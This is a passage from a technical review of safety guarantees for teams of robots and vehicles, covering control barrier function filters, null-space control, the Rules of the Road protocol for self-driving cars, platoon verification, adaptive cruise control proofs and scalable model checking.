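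*SC3BF* (2026) proves that when a single vehicle with limited steering and acceleration has to avoid a moving obstacle of limited speed, a filter can always find a permitted command. This result does not automatically extend to teams, where constraints from several neighbours can conflict. *Feasibility and Singularity in High-Order Safety-Critical Control for Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) notes that a drone's constraints may be impossible to satisfy together even if each is sound.

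*Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) presents an exact test of whether a permitted command exists at a given instant. The test compares what the constraints require with what the robots' motors can supply. If no permitted command exists, it also identifies the pairs of robots responsible. In 52 simulated conflicts, dropping the constraint for the identified pair restored a permitted command 94% of the time, while dropping the constraint for the closest pair rarely helped.

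The same mathematics yields a better way to split responsibility. At every step, a central program finds the split that leaves the worst-placed robot with as much leeway as possible, and each robot then calculates its own command. Sah and Keshavan compared it with an equal split and with one based on each robot's ability to move out of the way, the approach of *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026). They ran 160 tasks with six to twelve robots of differing strength in a square 5.2 metres wide:

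| How the robots split responsibility | Control steps without a solution | Runs that broke the safety distance |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 51.0% | 118 of 160 |
| By ability | 49.2% | 121 of 160 |
| Optimised at every step | 6.2% | 24 of 160 |

Sah and Keshavan prove that the test is correct and that any valid split preserves safety as long as every robot can meet its share. They measured the improvement but did not prove it. Even with the best split, robots came closer than the safety distance in 15% of runs. The tasks were difficult, with robots that could accelerate only along their current heading, and a fully central filter also had no solution in 5.6% of steps. The test covers only one instant at a time, so a positive result does not rule out a conflict a second later. It also does not prevent deadlock.

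Zhong and colleagues try to prevent conflicts by steering each drone so that all its neighbours are in roughly the same direction, since moving away from one then means moving away from all. They prove that constraints cannot contradict each other if every drone achieves this. However, the proof ignores the limits of the motors, and their program favours this arrangement but does not enforce it, so the benefit is not guaranteed. When two groups of 75 simulated drones flew at each other, 95.6% of the drones arrived without a collision, compared with 89.1% under an equal split, or about seven failures per flight instead of 16. In tests with four, six and eight real drones, none collided.

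In *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026) see a general dilemma in rules for splitting responsibility. As the team grows, the designer has to accept either more caution or more situations without a solution.

### Barrier functions learned from data

Writing a barrier function by hand is manageable for robots with simple motion but harder for dense groups of robots with complicated dynamics, so some researchers train a neural network to produce the function. Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025), in *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, represent the team as a graph in which each robot takes account of those around it. They also build symmetry into the neural network. For example, if the whole scene is rotated by 90 degrees, the robots' manoeuvres should rotate with it. The neural network does not have to learn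 each direction separately, so it needs less training data.

Because each robot processes only its local part of the graph, the same network can run in larger and denser groups than those it was trained on. Bousias and colleagues report that it was safer and completed more tasks than competing methods, but this was measured in simulation, not proved. The theorem about control barrier functions requires a permitted command in every relevant state, and training checks only a sample of states. A single state where the network's output is wrongly positive could be enough for a collision.

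*Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes learned safety certificates as good candidates for verification after training, although they generally have no formal guarantee. Its method searches a learned function for a set of states that the system provably never leaves, and it assumes a shallow network.

Engineers can also train the task controller and write the barrier function by hand. *LEARN* (2025) does this for teams of small drones. A neural network proposes commands, and a conventional filter corrects them. The filter's safety proof still applies, but the risks of deadlock and infeasibility remain.

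### Removing the part of a task that conflicts with avoidance

Null-space behavioural control, which Antonelli, Arrichiello and Chiaverini developed in the 2000s, also gives obstacle avoidance mathematical priority. Each task produces a desired velocity, and the program combines two of them as

v = v₁ + (I − J₁⁺J₁)v₂

Here v₁ is the velocity for avoidance and v₂ is the velocity for the lower-ranked task. The matrix J₁ describes how the robot's motion changes its distance to the obstacle, J₁⁺ is its pseudoinverse (a generalized inverse that also exists for non-square matrices), and I is the identity matrix. The expression in brackets removes every part of v₂ that would change the distance.

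For example, a robot might be exactly at its prescribed distance from an obstacle to the north while its task requires it to move at 0.8 metres per second north and 0.6 east. The program removes the northward part, so the robot moves east past the obstacle at 0.6 metres per second. If the task requires motion due north, nothing remains and the robot stops, as it would with the collision filter.

While avoidance is active, the projection removes all of the task's motion towards or away from the obstacle, whereas the barrier inequality allows a robot to approach as long as it can still stop. A robot on a flat floor can move in only two independent directions, so with the projection, avoiding two neighbours may leave no freedom to avoid a third. The program then still outputs a velocity, without indicating that it has ignored one of them, while a collision filter at least reports that it has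 no solution.

The usual proofs for null-space control show that the error in the top-ranked task converges to zero regardless of the lower-ranked tasks, and that the errors in those tasks also converge to zero if the tasks do not conflict. The proofs assume that the robot carries out each velocity command immediately. For the two robots approaching at 2 metres per second, that assumption leaves out the 2 metres they need to stop, so the engineer has to show separately that avoidance becomes active early enough.

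## Self-driving cars that all follow the same ranked rules

Wang and colleagues' collision filter keeps a team safe but can leave it standing still. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) presents a protocol for self-driving cars and proves that if every car follows it, no two cars ever collide, and in sufficiently light traffic every car eventually reaches its destination. Each car ranks safety and traffic law above its own progress, so the proofs cover a whole team of agents that put safety first.

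The idea of giving all agents the same rules dates back to at least 1995, when Shoham and Tennenholtz introduced "social laws". These restrict every agent's behaviour to guarantee something about the group, ideally without restricting anyone more than necessary. Driving on the right is an example. Finding a useful social law automatically is NP-complete in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Cai and colleagues designed their rules by hand.

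Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye published in 2017, also sets common rules for all cars, such as keeping a distance and yielding. Cai and colleagues object that RSS does not guarantee progress. In the doctoral thesis *Safe and Interpretable Autonomous Systems Design*, Cai (2021) adds that the RSS rules depend heavily on the traffic scenario.

### What each car may assume about the others

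The protocol builds on *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray, 2019). An assume-guarantee profile is an assume-guarantee contract written in terms of rankings. The car guarantees that it will follow its own ranking of properties such as safety, lawfulness and comfort, and assumes that every other driver's ranking belongs to a given set.

Phan-Minh and colleagues assume fairly little about other drivers, because some are human. They assume that every driver ranks safety highest and gives the law some place in the ranking, possibly below comfort or speed. The self-driving car obeys the law unless that would make a collision inevitable. It may also break the law to get out of a deadlock, if it can do so safely. Cars with different rankings are compatible if each car guarantees a ranking that the others allow for. A car is to blame when it causes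 an unwanted situation by violating its guarantee.

To compare two actions, the car predicts which properties each would satisfy, counts them in each tier and compares the counts from the top tier down. In one example, safety is in the top tier, lawfulness and avoiding deadlock are in the middle, and fuel efficiency, comfort and courtesy are at the bottom. An action that is safe, avoids deadlock and saves fuel scores (1, 1, 1). One that is safe, comfortable and courteous scores (1, 0, 2). The car chooses the first action because it satisfies more properties in the middle tier.

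This removes an ambiguity in rulebooks, which Censi and colleagues published in 2019. A rulebook also ranks a car's rules, but it deliberately leaves some of them unranked relative to each other, so it may not determine what the car should do. Phan-Minh and colleagues prove that their method yields exactly one order of preference, with ties, if every complete chain of priorities from top to bottom has the same length. However, all properties in a tier count equally, and a designer has to be willing to defend that. They also criticise rulebooks for making no explicit assumptions about other drivers, because nobody can guarantee the outcome without them.

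### Two safety-first cars and a piece of debris

Even if two cars know each other's rankings, they may not know what to do. In an example by Phan-Minh and colleagues, two cars both put safety first. Car Y finds debris in its lane while car X approaches from the other direction. Y can wait, or break a traffic law to pass the debris. X can keep its speed or accelerate.

| | Y waits | Y passes |
|---|---|---|
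| X keeps its speed | Safe, but Y is stuck | Safe, and Y gets past |
| X accelerates | Safe, and X gains time, but Y is stuck | Collision |

If Y waits, X does best to accelerate. If X keeps its speed, Y does best to pass. Each of these combinations is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither car can do better by changing only its own action. The rankings don't determine which equilibrium to choose. If X expects Y to wait while Y expects X to keep its speed, X accelerates, Y passes and they crash.

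Each car could instead choose the action that is safe whatever the other does. X would then keep its speed and Y would wait, although Y could have passed. To avoid this unnecessary wait, the cars need to communicate or share a convention, and the 2020 protocol requires both.

### Ten rules and a reserved right to brake

In the protocol's model, roads are grids of squares and time passes in steps. In each step, a car adjusts its speed and then drives straight, changes lanes or turns. Ten rules rank its possible actions:

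- **Safety (three rules):** The car doesn't hit other cars or fixed obstacles, and it turns left across oncoming traffic only if it can complete the turn safely.
- **Traffic law (four rules):** It obeys traffic lights, drives in the legal direction, enters a junction only if it can leave it again, and doesn't change lanes at a junction.
- **Progress (three rules):** It keeps its planned path reachable, doesn't move away from its destination and, if possible, gets closer.

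Safety and traffic law are the top two tiers, so the car considers progress only when choosing among actions that are equally good on both.

Every car also has a backup plan, which is to brake as hard as possible in a straight line until it stops. It may do this at any time and is not to blame for any resulting collision. To satisfy the safety rules, an action must avoid a collision now and leave the car able to carry out its backup plan safely. In Cai and colleagues' simulations, cars drive at up to three squares per step and can reduce their speed by one per step. A car braking from top speed moves two squares, then one, then stops, so it needs three free squares.

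Under the protocol, a car does not apply the rule against hitting other cars when it chooses an action to propose. It applies the rule later, when it decides whether to carry out the proposal. If the rule applied from the start, a car would never propose a lane change that required another car to slow down, and it could get stuck in the wrong lane whenever traffic was dense.

### One lane change, step by step

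Cars take turns in an order set by their positions. When cars travel in the same direction on the same road, those ahead act first and those behind respond. Cars exactly alongside each other act simultaneously, and cars on different roads have no order between them. Each car works out this order only for the cars near it. Because the order follows positions along a line, it can never form a circle in which every car waits for the next. Cai and colleagues call this a "quasi-simultaneous" game because all cars act once per step, but not all at the same moment.

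In the following example, car A is stationary in the right lane at square 4. It needs to turn left at the next junction, and this is its last chance to change lanes. Car B is at square 0 in the left lane, approaching at three squares per step.

1. **Intentions.** A intends to move diagonally to square 5 in the left lane. B intends to keep its speed.
2. **Conflict.** B would be at square 3 after this step and would need three more squares to stop. It could no longer stop behind A, so the two intentions conflict.
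3. **Request.** A checks whether B can make enough room by braking. If B brakes now, it stops at square 3, two squares behind A. A may therefore send B a conflict request.
4. **Tokens.** A car gains a token for every step in which it gets no closer to its destination, and loses all its tokens when it does. A has waited for four steps and has four tokens, while B has none. A wins and changes lanes, and B brakes.

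If A were stopped at square 2, the lane change would take it to square 3, where B would hit it even with full braking. A could not then send a request, however many tokens it had. Waiting can earn a car the right to slow others down only if they still have enough room to stop.

If both cars had no tokens, the one with the higher identification number would win. If B won, it would drive on and A would receive a token, which would give A priority over the next car that had just moved forward. B cannot send A a request, because cars may send requests only to cars alongside or behind them.

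Cai and colleagues adapted this mechanism from the drinking philosophers problem, which Chandy and Misra published in 1984. In that problem, neighbours compete for shared bottles and use a local rule to decide who goes first. Here, the cars compete for squares of road.

### Proving that everyone can always stop

As in the proof for Mitsch and colleagues' ground robot, the invariant has to be stronger than the absence of collisions. Here it is that every car has a safe backup plan. Cai and colleagues assume that this is true at the start. They then have to show that if it is true at the beginning of a step, each car chooses an action that causes no collision and leaves every car with a safe backup plan. A car always has at least one acceptable action, which is to brake. For its other actions, the proof distinguishes four cases:

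| Where the other car is | Why both cars keep a safe backup plan |
|---|---|
| Ahead | It acts first, so the car behind can respond to what it does. |
| Behind | Driving straight is no worse for it than braking, which it already allows for. A lane change in front of it is possible only if it can still stop. |
| Alongside | At most one of the two cars wins the right to change lanes, and the other stays in its lane. |
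| On another road | Crossing traffic stops at red lights, and cars that turn left wait until the turn is safe. |

The last two cases depend most clearly on the shared protocol. A car's own safety check assumes that the others are not acting at the same time, so two cars that move simultaneously are safe only because both use the same method to determine the winner. At a junction, a car with a green light relies on crossing traffic to stop. The weaker assumptions of 2019 would not be enough here, because they allow for drivers who sometimes break the law.

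The lane-change example shows how a different convention could cause a crash. If B also puts safety first but its developer gave priority to cars already in the lane, B is programmed to assume that A will wait. B continues at full speed to square 3 while A moves to square 5. If A then has to stop, B will hit it, because B cannot stop before square 6. Robots from different developers may well follow different conventions.

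Cai and colleagues wrote out their proofs by hand, and the text contains errors that a theorem prover would probably have exposed. The 2020 paper states two traffic rules backwards, so a car would satisfy one by getting stuck in a junction and the other by changing lanes there. Cai's thesis corrects both. The paper and the thesis also differ on whether a safe backup plan has to satisfy the top two tiers of rules or the top three. These errors don't appear to undermine the main argument, but a car programmed with the paper's rules exactly as written would be dangerous.

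### Gridlock around a city block

Cai and colleagues' liveness theorem depends on the tokens being fair. A waiting car keeps gaining tokens while every car that moves forward loses its own, so the waiting car eventually has the most. The proof then works backwards from the exits of the map. Cars near an exit leave and make room for the cars behind them, which in turn make room for cars on the roads leading there.

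This argument fails if the roads depend on each other in a circle, as they can in a city. Suppose cars fill all four sides of a block and the car at the front of each side needs a space on the next. None of them can move. Tokens don't help because they only determine who may use a free square, and no square is free. The cars also can't break the law to escape, since the protocol ranks traffic law above progress.

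The theorem excludes this deadlock by limiting the number of cars:

N < M − 1

N is the number of cars on the whole map, and M is the number of squares in the map's smallest loop, not counting junctions. If each side of the smallest block has ten squares, M is 40 and the map may contain at most 38 cars. Even if all 38 were on that loop, two squares would be free. A car can move into a free square, which frees the square it left for the car behind it.

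The limit depends on the smallest loop, so it doesn't rise with the size of the city. A map with 100 such blocks would still be limited to 38 cars. Cai describes the condition as conservative because it allows for the worst possible combination of cars and destinations.

The theorem also requires traffic lights at every junction, red phases long enough for waiting cars to change lanes, and no more than two lanes in each direction. Cars may not change their planned routes and must leave the map when they reach their destinations. "Eventually" has no time limit, so a car taking a thousand steps to cross one junction is consistent with the theorem.

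### When the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that requests, token counts and intentions always arrive correctly. In the lane-change example, suppose A learns that it has more tokens than B, but A's messages then fail to reach B. A changes lanes while B keeps its speed as if A were staying in the right lane, and the cars may crash. Requiring A to wait for B's confirmation would be safer, because a lost message would then delay the lane change instead of causing a collision.

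The guarantees hold for any top speed, acceleration and braking power, but only if all cars have the same values. If B were a truck that could reduce its speed only every second step, it would need six squares to stop instead of three, and would hit A at square 5. Cai and colleagues think the protocol would be easy to extend to other kinds of car, but they did not do so. Known differences should be manageable, since A could use the truck's real stopping distance in its calculations. Worn brakes are harder to account for because neither vehicle may know about them.

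Cars need precise information about the positions, speeds and intentions of the cars around them, and about the state of the traffic lights. Phan-Minh and colleagues describe what can happen otherwise. Two cars approach a junction with a yellow light. Car X's software wrongly predicts that the light is about to turn red, while car Y's software correctly predicts that there is time for both cars. Each assumes that the other has made the same prediction, so X slows down and Y drives on. They collide, although both rank safety highest and each chooses the best action given its own information.

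The proof does not cover pedestrians or cyclists, because the model contains only fixed obstacles and cars that follow the protocol. A pedestrian has no tokens and cannot answer a conflict request. The guarantee for Mitsch and colleagues' ground robot requires much less information about the people around it, essentially their top speed, but it covers only collisions that happen while the robot is moving.

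Some drivers may also refuse to cooperate. Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2021) acknowledge on a conference poster about the protocol that other agents can deliberately make safety impossible, for example by swerving into a car's stopping distance. The journal version, *Rules of the Road* (2023), presents the protocol as a behavioural contract that also makes it possible to assign blame. Assigning blame could help settle an insurance claim and give manufacturers a reason to comply, but it doesn't prevent a car from swerving.

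### No collisions, but many cars still on the road

Cai and colleagues simulated the protocol on a straight road, a small grid of city blocks and a large one. They ran 100 simulations of 250 steps on each map. Cars appeared at random at the entrances, and each received a random destination.

| Map | Collisions | Cars that arrived within the 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 0 | 77% |
| Small city grid | 0 | 36% |
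| Large city grid | 0 | 43% |

The simulated cars communicated perfectly and had identical brakes, so a collision would have revealed a mistake in the program or the proof. But the lack of collisions is only weak evidence that the protocol would work with lost messages or faulty sensors.

The low arrival rates are consistent with the liveness theorem, because cars kept entering during the simulation and those that appeared near the end had little time to cross the map. No deadlock occurred even though the simulations contained more cars than the theorem allows. This suggests that the limit on traffic is stricter than necessary in many situations, although 250 steps may be too few for a rare deadlock to develop. The results don't distinguish cars that entered late from cars that queued for a long time, so they don't show how much the shared rules delay cars.

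## Vehicle platoons and the cost of verifying larger groups

A platoon is a line of vehicles driving a few metres apart. A professional driver controls the first vehicle, and software controls the others. Cai and colleagues' cars follow shared rules from the moment they enter the map, but a vehicle must request to join a platoon, so its software can check that joining is safe before any cooperation begins.

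Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, verified software that makes such decisions. If a lorry wants to join in front of vehicle X, the procedure is as follows:

1. The lorry sends the platoon's leader a request that states its intended position.
2. If the platoon has not reached its maximum length, the leader tells X to fall back.
3. When X has opened a gap of about 17 metres, the leader sends the lorry its agreement.
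4. The lorry's driver changes lanes by hand. Software then takes over the lorry's speed and approaches the vehicle ahead.
5. When that vehicle is less than 20 metres away, software also takes over the steering, and the lorry reports to the leader.
6. The leader tells X to close up to the normal distance of about 5 metres.

To leave the platoon, a vehicle asks for permission, increases its distance to the maximum, switches to manual control and changes lanes. It may leave without permission only in an emergency.

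Under these rules, the lorry may not change lanes without the leader's agreement, and its software may not steer until the lorry is close to the vehicle ahead.

### Checking decisions and timing separately

The decision-making program consists of goals, beliefs and plans, where a belief is a stored message or sensor report. The plan for changing lanes, for example, can run only if the program has the goal of joining and the belief that the leader has agreed. Kamali and colleagues verified the program itself instead of a model of it, which they consider important for certification. Their model checker, AJPF, explores every combination of messages and sensor reports that one vehicle's program can receive. This took about 12 hours, which ruled out checking a whole platoon this way. AJPF also cannot check timing properties.

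They therefore built a second model by hand from timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. This model reduces each program to the messages it exchanges with other vehicles and with its own controls. They then used a different model checker, Uppaal, to check a leader and three other vehicles.

| | Decisions | Timing and coordination |
|---|---|---|
| What they checked | The program of one vehicle | A hand-built model of a leader and three vehicles |
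| A safety property | If a vehicle never believes that the leader has agreed, it never starts to change lanes. | If a vehicle has the leader's agreement, the vehicle behind the gap has already made room. |
| A liveness property | A vehicle that requests to join and receives the agreement eventually starts to change lanes. | After a request to join, the vehicle behind the intended position eventually makes room. |
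| Time needed | About 12 hours | Less than 3 seconds |

All the properties in the paper held. Uppaal also confirmed that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds and leaving between 30 and 50. These limits are higher than the totals of the paper's durations for the individual steps, which are 30 to 70 seconds for joining and 20 to 40 for leaving. The model may contain delays that the paper does not mention.

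Kamali and colleagues prove that both sets of results hold for the whole system. For the decision check, they replaced the vehicle's surroundings with a version that has no clocks and permits everything the real surroundings can do, and more. A program that behaves correctly there also behaves correctly in the more restricted real system. The timing check is valid because the model treats the program's computation as instantaneous. The method works only if every property is about either beliefs or time. Neither model checker could test "Within five seconds, the lorry believes that it may change lanes", because it combines the two.

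The separation made it easier to extend the system. The 2016 study assumed that lane changes were safe. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) added a controller to check this. Each vehicle has a *reservation*, which is the stretch of road it occupies plus its braking distance. Before changing lanes, it places a *claim* on the new lane, much like a turn signal. If the claim overlaps another vehicle's claim or reservation, the lane change might be unsafe. Otherwise, the vehicle turns the claim into a reservation and holds space in both lanes while it moves across. The decision-making program needed only minor changes, so the researchers did not have to verify its earlier properties again.

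### What neither check covers

The decision check shows that the program acts correctly on its beliefs, but those beliefs can be false. If a faulty sensor reports that the lorry is in the correct lane, the program switches on the automatic speed control even though the lorry is still in the wrong lane.

Several of the printed formulas are also weaker than the rules they represent. The lorry must not change lanes before the leader agrees, but these formulas only cover the case where the agreement never arrives. A lorry that changes lanes and receives the agreement ten seconds later would therefore satisfy them. Kamali and colleagues do print the stronger version for lane changes and explain that the other formulas can take the same form.

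The software that keeps vehicles apart was deliberately left out of the verification, because control engineers have established methods for it. This omission matters when a message is lost. The leader waits a limited time for the lorry's report and, if none arrives, tells X to close the gap. If the lorry has already changed lanes and only its report is missing, X receives this order while the lorry is in front of it, and only X's distance control prevents a collision.

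The verified program also has no procedure for slow communication. Kamali and colleagues wanted the platoon to stay safe during short delays and to dissolve after long ones. When they added these two procedures, the number of states grew so much that AJPF could not verify any property. The procedures were left out so that the check could finish, even though responding to faults ranks near the top of a safety-first hierarchy.

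### Safe behind one car, safe behind them all

Five years earlier, Loos, Platzer and Nistor had verified distance control itself in *Adaptive Cruise Control*. They proved that cars on a motorway never collide if each keeps a safe distance from the car directly ahead. The proof holds for any number of cars and lanes.

Cars differ in how hard they brake, so the proof uses two limits. Every car can brake at a rate of at least b, and no car brakes harder than B. A car at position x with speed v is safely behind a leader at position x_L with speed v_L if

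x + v²/(2b) < x_L + v_L²/(2B)

The left side is where the follower stops if its brakes are weak, and the right side is where the leader stops if its brakes are strong. If both cars drive at 25 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the follower needs 62.5 metres to stop and the leader needs 39.1, so the gap must be more than 23.4 metres.

Like Mitsch and colleagues' ground robot, the car needs extra room to cover the time until its next decision. If it can accelerate at 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.1 seconds, it may keep its speed or accelerate only if the gap is more than 26.4 metres, and must brake otherwise.

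By this rule, at the same speed and reaction time, a platoon with gaps of 5 metres is safe only if its strongest brakes are no more than about 3% stronger than its weakest. A leader that approves requests to join would therefore need information about how well each vehicle brakes, which Kamali and colleagues' procedure does not require.

The argument for two cars extends easily to a whole lane. Suppose car 3 follows car 2, which follows car 1. Even with weak brakes, car 3 stops behind the earliest point where car 2 could stop with strong brakes. Car 2, even with weak brakes, likewise stops behind the earliest point where car 1 could stop. Car 3 is therefore safely behind car 1, although it has no information about car 1. The same argument applies to each car further down the lane. Reaction delays do not add up along the line, because each car already has enough room to stop whatever happens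 ahead.

Loos and colleagues organised their proof in the same way. The details of braking and acceleration appear only in the part about two cars, so an engineer who replaces the cruise control has to redo only that part.

They treat a lane change as one car disappearing from a lane and another appearing in the next, and for a time the car exists in both. A car may leave a lane whenever it can safely enter the next one. It may enter only if it would be safely behind the car ahead and the car behind would be safely behind it.

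Under the rule used by Loos and colleagues, a merging car waits for a gap, and other cars never have to make room. In a single lane change, the car ahead could safely speed up and the car behind could safely slow down to make a gap. But if two cars merge at the same time, one in front of car M and one behind it, M would have to slow down for the first and speed up for the second, and it cannot do both. The rule avoids this conflict, but a car in dense traffic may wait forever for a gap. Their theorem covers only collisions, so it doesn't guarantee that a waiting car will ever merge.

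The theorem assumes straight lanes and accurate sensors. Every car must also receive new information about the car ahead within the maximum reaction time, whether from sensors or by radio. *Efficiency analysis of formally verified adaptive cruise controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) examines how to choose this limit. A longer maximum reaction time makes a radio message more likely to arrive in time but forces cars to accelerate less.

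### Why the argument needs a line

In a lane, each car has one car directly ahead, and braking never brings it closer to violating its own safety condition. The car behind is responsible for meeting its own condition. So, unlike the robot in Wang and colleagues' filter, a car between two others never has to brake for one and speed up for the other.

The formula subtracts the leader's braking distance from the gap a follower needs, because the leader is moving away. When two robots meet head-on, neither is the leader, and both braking distances add to the gap. The two robots in the example for Wang and colleagues' filter needed at least 2 metres between them to brake from a head-on approach. If one followed the other at the same speed, their braking distances would cancel out, and they would need only enough space to cover the distance travelled during the reaction time.

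At a crossing, the order can also form a loop in which each of four vehicles must give way to the next. In open space, a robot that stops for one neighbour may be in the path of another that can no longer stop. Engineers can still prove safety, but they need extra rules, such as Cai and colleagues' traffic lights and tokens, or a check of how the robots' behaviours combine.

### Expanding only the modes that occur

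Verifying combinations directly takes a lot of work because each added vehicle multiplies their number. *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that avoids much of this work. Engineers write each agent's decisions in Python and add a map and a description of the sensors. Each agent is always in one of a few modes, such as cruising or changing lanes.

Verse performs reachability analysis in short time steps. After each step, it checks the safety conditions and tests which agents could now change mode. For each possible change, it starts a new branch and repeats the process. It never lists combinations of modes that the agents cannot reach. With seven cars on a five-lane road, it encountered 37 combinations and finished in 90 seconds on a laptop.

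Li and colleagues compared Verse with JuliaReach, an established reachability analysis tool that needs every combination of modes listed in advance. In one test, the first vehicle of a platoon brakes, and every other vehicle brakes when it comes within 18 metres of one ahead. The vehicles must stay at least one metre apart. Each can cruise, brake or stand still, so *N* vehicles have 3ᴺ combinations of modes.

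| Vehicles | Combinations Verse visited | Time with Verse | Time with JuliaReach | Smallest gap Verse could guarantee | Smallest gap JuliaReach could guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 9 | 1.8 s | 77.5 s | 11.13 m | 11.88 m |
| 3 | 7 of 27 | 6.2 s | 242.6 s | 7.70 m | 11.90 m |
| 4 | 11 of 81 | 21.5 s | 446.8 s | 4.26 m | 11.97 m |

Verse was 21 to 42 times as fast. In another test, two cars changed lanes on a three-lane road. JuliaReach needed a model with 11,025 combinations and took 241 seconds, while Verse visited five combinations and took less than six seconds.

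Verse gains this speed by giving up precision. The actual smallest gap between the vehicles is between 11.5 and 12.9 metres, and JuliaReach's guarantees stay close to that. The gap Verse can guarantee shrinks by about 3.4 metres with each additional vehicle. Verse stores the possible values of each variable as a separate range and loses the relationships between variables, so uncertainty about when one vehicle brakes carries over to the next and accumulates. If the trend continued, Verse could guarantee only about 0.8 metres for five vehicles and would fail to confirm the one-metre requirement, even though the platoon would be as safe as before.

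Verse's running time also more than triples with each added vehicle, so visiting few combinations only delays the problem of group size.

The results apply to a specific scenario. When Li and colleagues replaced a map of straight lanes with one that had curved lanes, three cars that had kept their distance could come too close. Many platoons use controllers that continuously adjust a vehicle's speed to the position of the vehicle ahead. Verse cannot represent these controllers because it allows agents to influence each other only when they change mode.

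### One proof for every group size

A result for one group size does not automatically hold for the next, so parameterised verification checks whether a property holds for every number of agents. *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020) describes such a system as an infinite family of systems, one for each number of agents. Loos and colleagues proved that a property holds for any number of cars, but they had to find the argument themselves. An algorithm that could do this for any system would be far more useful.

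Whether a group of any size can reach a bad state is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) cites a 1986 proof of this by Apt and Kozen. Roughly, the reason is that a group of agents can act as a computer in which each agent stores a little of the data. Checking groups of every size is then like checking whether a program with unlimited memory ever reaches a certain line, which no algorithm can do in general. Proofs about particular systems are still possible, and for some restricted classes of system an algorithm always works.

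One way to verify larger groups is to find a *cutoff*, a group size whose result also holds for all larger groups. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a class of systems in which the cutoff is the number of agents that the property mentions. All agents in this class are identical, and each action involves either one agent or all of them. Additional agents can copy an existing one, so they never block a joint action. They also cannot act on another agent individually, so they do not change what the original agents can do.

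In one example, robots drive along parallel tracks and must stop in a target zone, although their position sensors may be off by one step. Checking one robot is enough to prove that no robot in a group of any size stops too early or drives out of the zone. Checking a property about what one robot can infer about another required two robots and took less than 0.1 seconds. The model checker did not finish a direct check of a group of 90 within an hour.

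The cutoff in this example is so small because each robot has its own track. This also means that robots cannot collide, so the example excludes the kind of encounter that makes teams dangerous.

The 2015 method also lets robots act on a shared environment one at a time, and one robot's actions can change what another senses. Kouvaros and Lomuscio used the method to test the alpha algorithm, which is supposed to keep a swarm together. Under this algorithm, a robot that loses contact with the others turns around, and when it regains contact it turns in a random direction. The property they checked requires, among other things, that every robot be in contact again and again, forever.

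First, the program keeps a few robots and replaces the rest with a summary that records which states they occupy, but not how many robots are in each. If the property holds for this simplified swarm, it holds for every larger swarm. If it fails, the counterexample may not occur in any actual swarm, so the program searches for a cutoff.

For the alpha algorithm on a grid of 5 by 5 squares, the cutoff was three. The property fails for three robots and therefore for every larger swarm. In the counterexample, two robots go east and stay in contact. The third goes west, loses contact and turns around. It follows the others east at the same speed, so it never catches up. Finding the cutoff took about nine minutes and checking three robots took 15 seconds, while a direct check of seven robots timed out.

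This is a strong result about staying together, but the model has no collision avoidance, and all the robots start on the same square. Kouvaros and Lomuscio explain that their method requires an environment with finitely many states, so it cannot examine collision avoidance. The search for a cutoff may also never end, because some swarms have no cutoff. In *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (2016), they give cutoff procedures for three classes of system that differ in how agents interact.

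A platoon's size also changes while it operates, which makes verification harder. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues studied systems that agents can join and leave at any time. Verifying such systems is undecidable in general too, but the researchers found one class for which an algorithm always gives an answer.

### Learned policies, checked in pairs

Engineers can also keep the group small and divide it into pairs. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) does this for drones whose neural networks have learned how to move and what messages to send. In the simulation, three to seven drones search a 20-by-20 grid for three targets. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one square, and sends one of 128 messages to nearby drones.

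The networks are too complex to check directly, so Farooq and Iqbal trained a decision tree to imitate each one. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of simple questions, such as whether the nearest target is within a certain distance. With five drones, each tree had about 1,800 questions and chose the same action as its network in 97.9% of test cases. Farooq and Iqbal then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities.

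PRISM examined two drones at a time, while a statistical model based on 1,000 simulated missions represented the others. Any collision involves at least two drones, so the chance of a collision somewhere in the team is at most the sum of the chances for all pairs. The check took 52 minutes for five drones, which form 10 pairs, and 3 hours and 46 minutes for seven, which form 21.

For five drones, 16 of the 18 properties met their targets, including all five safety properties. The probability of a collision was 0.3% per mission, below the 1% limit. The drones missed one performance target and one teamwork target. They found all three objects within 200 steps in 43.8% of missions instead of the required 50%, and they divided up their roles less often than required.

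A limit of 1% per mission is much weaker than the invariants proved for cars and ground robots, which rule out all collisions under the proofs' assumptions. The training did not put safety first either. A drone lost one point for a collision and the team gained ten for each target, so reaching a target could outweigh several collisions.

The result for the trees also does not guarantee anything about the networks. Farooq and Iqbal prove a limit on how much the two can differ by adding up the 2.1% disagreement over 200 steps. This limit allows a collision probability as high as 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. They therefore simulated 10,000 missions with the original networks and found collisions in 0.2% of them. This is good evidence for missions that start in the same way as the simulated ones, but they could have obtained it without the trees.

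Adding up the risk for each pair becomes a problem as the team grows. For seven drones, the sum was 0.41%, close to the 0.38% in simulation. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that each pair's figure could be off by 0.08 percentage points, or 1.68 points for all 21 pairs. They conclude that the total would still be well below 1%, but the possible error alone is more than 1 point. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so a risk of 0.03% for each would add up to 1.35%, and the method could no longer confirm that the team meets the limit.

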